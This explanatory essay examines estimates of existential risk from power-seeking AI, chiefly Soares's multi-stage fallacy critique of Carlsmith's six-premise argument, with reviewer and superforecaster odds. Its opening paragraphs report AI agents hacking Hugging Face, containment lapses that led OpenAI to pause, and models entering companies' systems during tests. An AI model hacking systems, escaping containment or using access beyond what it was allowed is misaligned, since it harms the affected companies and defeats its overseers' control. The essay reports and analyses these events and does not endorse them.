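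Governments responded too, though less decisively. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). It is unclear how much the break-ins influenced these talks.

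Meanwhile, companies kept releasing more capable models. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its own models entered real companies' systems during tests. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the same month it announced its training delay.

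Soares predicted that a warning shot probably wouldn't "even make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research. OpenAI's pauses and new restrictions are at least a dent, and they look more like the response Carlsmith expected, in which developers change their practices and courts and governments get involved. But research continued, as Soares also predicted. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and by early December neither the lawsuit nor the talks had required anyone to stop building more capable systems.

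Much of what OpenAI changed also fits Carlsmith's worry that developers will treat the symptom. Cutting off internet access and stopping a model faster make an escape less likely and less harmful, but they don't change what the model would try to do if it got out. OpenAI paused again in September after a new lapse in containment, about a month after announcing the first pause.

Still, few people would expect a break-in to shut down an industry, so a modest response does not prove that society would fail to act on a much larger warning. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, and much of its effect on American nuclear power came over the following years. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it is too early to tell whether governments will go further.

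## Does multiplying the steps make the risk look too small?

Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his odds. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who split a claim into steps, give each step a probability and multiply them tend to get an answer that is much too low. He called this the multi-stage fallacy. If he is right, some of the gap between their estimates of 5% and 77% comes from how Carlsmith laid out the argument rather than from disagreement about AI.

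### How moderate odds produce a small number

A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may give every step about 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5%, and six multiply to 1.6%. Carlsmith presented his argument in six steps and again in three, and got about 5% both times. Soares noticed that 5% is close to the geometric mean of 1.6% and 12.5%, and worried that Carlsmith's probabilities came mostly from the fallacy.

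Carlsmith seems to have kept the two versions consistent, so this match is weaker evidence than an independent check would be. If he had been giving moderate odds out of habit, his three-step version should have come out well above his six-step one. Instead he gave the last two of the three steps only 35% and 20%, roughly what his longer list implies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI named the fallacy. In a 2016 post, he criticized the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through and given him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's odds for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

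Yudkowsky blamed three errors for estimates that come out too low. People don't revise their odds for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps came true, and Carlsmith worded his premises that way. Thorstad drops this condition when he restates them, so multiplying the probabilities in his version is correct only if the premises are independent. But even people who know to assume the earlier steps came true may not adjust their probabilities enough.

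Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing in a competent society and an 80% chance in an incompetent one. Before any safeguard has failed, each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence that society is incompetent, so the chance that the second safeguard fails rises to 68%. After two failures, the chance that the third fails is 76%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 26%, about twice the naive estimate.

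Soares expected something similar with AI. He argued that if the future follows the first stages somebody named in advance, the reasoning behind them was probably at least partly right, so the later stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that the common cause might be a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. But he saw little reason to think that the difficulty of alignment depends on when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds.

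Soares also tried the test on himself. He guessed that his odds for six steps would multiply to less than 77%, and they came to 69%. This fits the fallacy, but he had rounded each figure to the nearest 5%, which could explain much of the drop. For example, two equally likely steps that multiply to 95% each have odds of about 97.5%, which he would have had to write as 95% or 100%.

### Turning the argument around

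Carlsmith's appendix also states the argument positively, so that humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the original premises is false. He added this version because some readers think it virtuous to be skeptical and give low odds to whatever claim is in front of them. Soares replied that the rewording doesn't fix the multi-stage fallacy. When any one of several things is enough for survival, giving each a 50% chance puts the chance of survival at 87.5% with three steps and about 98% with six. He wanted to see a case in which survival also requires several things to go right.

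In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be properly uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

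Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its total chance is 22.5% plus 30% of the remaining 77.5%, or about 46%. To reach the 95% that Carlsmith's original estimate implies, the chance of surviving when a condition fails would have to be about 94%. Anyone who accepts both Soares's illustrative odds and Carlsmith's original estimate must therefore believe that the three conditions hardly matter.

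Soares made the case at greater length in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), by which time he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People had told him that he seemed to expect catastrophe to come about through an unlikely series of events, and he answered that survival is the outcome that requires one. In his view, the world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to make things good, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and the organization that gets there first has to work well enough to tell a real solution from a fake one. He divided each of these into further requirements, such as not leaking the technology and spotting every lethal problem early enough to solve it.

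Soares himself raised the objection that such a long list could commit the same fallacy in reverse. He conceded that the requirements are correlated, since a humanity able to meet one is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He added that, however long the list gets, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought that chance was small, and again cited the response to Covid-19. His confidence therefore depends much more on a single judgment about competence than on the number of things that could go wrong.

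One commenter, titotal, objected that Soares had left out a step. Soares's list assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which titotal thought quite unlikely. Shortening a list to avoid multiplying small doubts can hide a doubtful assumption.

The dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book. A reader called Nostream put the risk at 10% to 20%, arguing that any one of several departures from the book's story would be enough to lower it. *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies* called this a form of the "conjunction fallacy fallacy," Yudkowsky's earlier name for the multi-stage fallacy. That criticism is fair only if a single departure would change how the catastrophe happens without preventing it.

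### Carlsmith's defense of his steps

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to be true. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought anyone judging that claim should break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The skill, in his view, is in choosing steps that reflect how many separate things an argument needs, without adding more.

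Carlsmith also suggested handling common causes by making them premises. If Trump's skill as a campaigner drives his chances at every stage, a forecaster should estimate how likely it is that he is a skilled campaigner, and then allow for the chance that he wins without being one. Carlsmith hoped to try this with AI, using factors such as timelines and civilizational competence. He sketched a version with two premises, that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely doom is if it does.

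He thought three steps were close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each step for different reasons, so he rejected the suggestion that he had lengthened the argument to get a smaller answer. He also didn't think his premises missed many routes to catastrophe, because almost any story in which AI takes over includes a trillion dollars of damage along the way. He doubted that cases outside his premises made up close to half the risk.

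This addresses the complaint about overlooked routes fairly well. It helps less with the other two errors, because a list of truly necessary steps can still lead people to give each step a moderate probability or to revise their estimates too little as they go.

### What the reviewers' odds show

The odds that Carlsmith collected from reviewers allow a rough check. The table below shows the product of each reviewer's odds for the six premises, next to the overall risk by 2070 that the reviewer gave. The last column shows the product if the premises about possibility and incentives are both treated as certain. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace are philosophers, and Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher.

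| Reviewer | Product of odds | Stated risk | Product if the first two premises are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77% or more | 81% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% | 23% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% | 28% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Wallace (no odds for catastrophe) | 1.7% | 2% | 21% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
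| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

A second anonymous reviewer gave no odds for alignment difficulty and put the total below 0.001%.

Only Soares and Kokotajlo stated a risk well above the product of their probabilities for the six premises, and both had raised the multi-stage fallacy as a concern. Most of the others probably got their overall risk by multiplying, so the fact that it matches the product doesn't show that the product is right. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, but that includes catastrophes the six premises don't cover.

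Reviewers who gave alignment difficulty a high probability mostly gave disempowerment a high one too. Someone who trusts Kokotajlo and Garfinkel equally would average their odds to 45% for alignment difficulty and about 63% for disempowerment, and multiplying these gives 28%. But if alignment turns out to be hard, that is a reason to trust Kokotajlo more on the later steps. Multiplying each man's odds first and then averaging the results accounts for this, and gives 38%. This example leaves out the other premises, but it shows how much Soares's point about later steps can matter.

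The fallacy explains very little about Thorstad's estimate, at the bottom of the table. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, which are far from cautious, middling odds. He doubts the argument for a substantive reason. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, someone has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The fallacy is a better explanation of Garfinkel's estimate. He gave alignment difficulty 15% and every other premise at least 30%, but still ended up at 0.4%.

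The reviewers' estimates range from Thorstad's to Soares's, which differ by a factor of almost four million. This is strong evidence that informed readers do not reach the same number from Carlsmith's arguments. It is not a reason to settle on the middle of the range, because Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers for their comments and they are not a representative sample of any group.

### Superforecasters and GPT-4

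Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to give a similar survey to 21 "superforecasters," people with unusually good records of prediction. As of May 2023, their median probabilities for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of their direct estimates for the whole argument was 1%.

A fivefold difference doesn't have to come from the fallacy, because the product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median final answer even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 20% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 20%, and the third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and these multiply to 4%. But the three people's final answers are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median answer is 18%.

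The survey also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a higher or lower answer than estimating the risk directly. Their replies would be better evidence than the medians, but Carlsmith's summary of the results doesn't tally them. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. Their 5% for disempowerment, against his 40%, reflects a real disagreement about what would happen.

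Carlsmith did not move far toward the superforecasters' figure. The arguments he had read did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He also thought their 40% for the catastrophe premise was largely a judgment about ethics.

There is little direct evidence on whether multiplying steps makes forecasts worse. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, wrote that its best forecasters used the method all the time, in a Facebook discussion that a reader quoted under Yudkowsky's post. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) tested the method on GPT-4 with 100 questions from a forecasting site, comparing answers that gave only a probability with answers that listed the necessary factors, estimated each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates. Multiplying did better,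 with an average logarithmic score of −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect.

The result surprised niplav, who had given the opposite a 75% chance. niplav's best guess is that multiplying does push answers toward zero but also makes the forecaster think harder, which more than offsets the bias. The comparison can't separate these effects because the model had no room to reason when it answered directly. A bias toward zero would also have improved the score if most of the questions resolved "no."

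### How the odds have aged

Carlsmith's estimate has moved toward Soares's. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, about a year after publishing the report. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline and didn't tie the figure to his six premises, so it may not be a further increase. But he said that a year of working out the most promising plan for alignment had made him more pessimistic.

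Figures like this are no longer unusual in public discussion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that millions of people had just learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives has also drawn criticism. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky ridiculed the 5% estimate for allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the premise is much narrower, covering only strong incentives to build APS systems, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter would have said 90% or 95%, since a different kind of system might prove more competitive, but agreed that the report suffered from the multi-stage fallacy. Raising the premise from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's original estimate only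 from about 5% to just over 6%.

As of December 2026, the incentives are hard to doubt, since the leading AI companies are all competing to build systems that plan and act on their own. Carlsmith's 65% for possibility also looks too low. In July, AI agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face, and hacking is one of the tasks he counted as bringing real power. It is less clear how well such systems understand what they could do with more power, but developers have more than four decades until 2070 to improve them.

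Treating both premises as certain doubles Carlsmith's original estimate to about 10%, as Kokotajlo had calculated. It raises some reviewers' estimates more. Wallace's goes from 2% to 21%, because much of his optimism came from giving the possibility premise only a 10% chance, and the median for the eleven reviewers in the table rises from 3.5% to 21%. These figures assume everyone's odds for the later premises stay the same. Soares would say those odds should rise, both because the argument's first two steps have held and because capable systems are arriving early, which leaves less time to make them safe.
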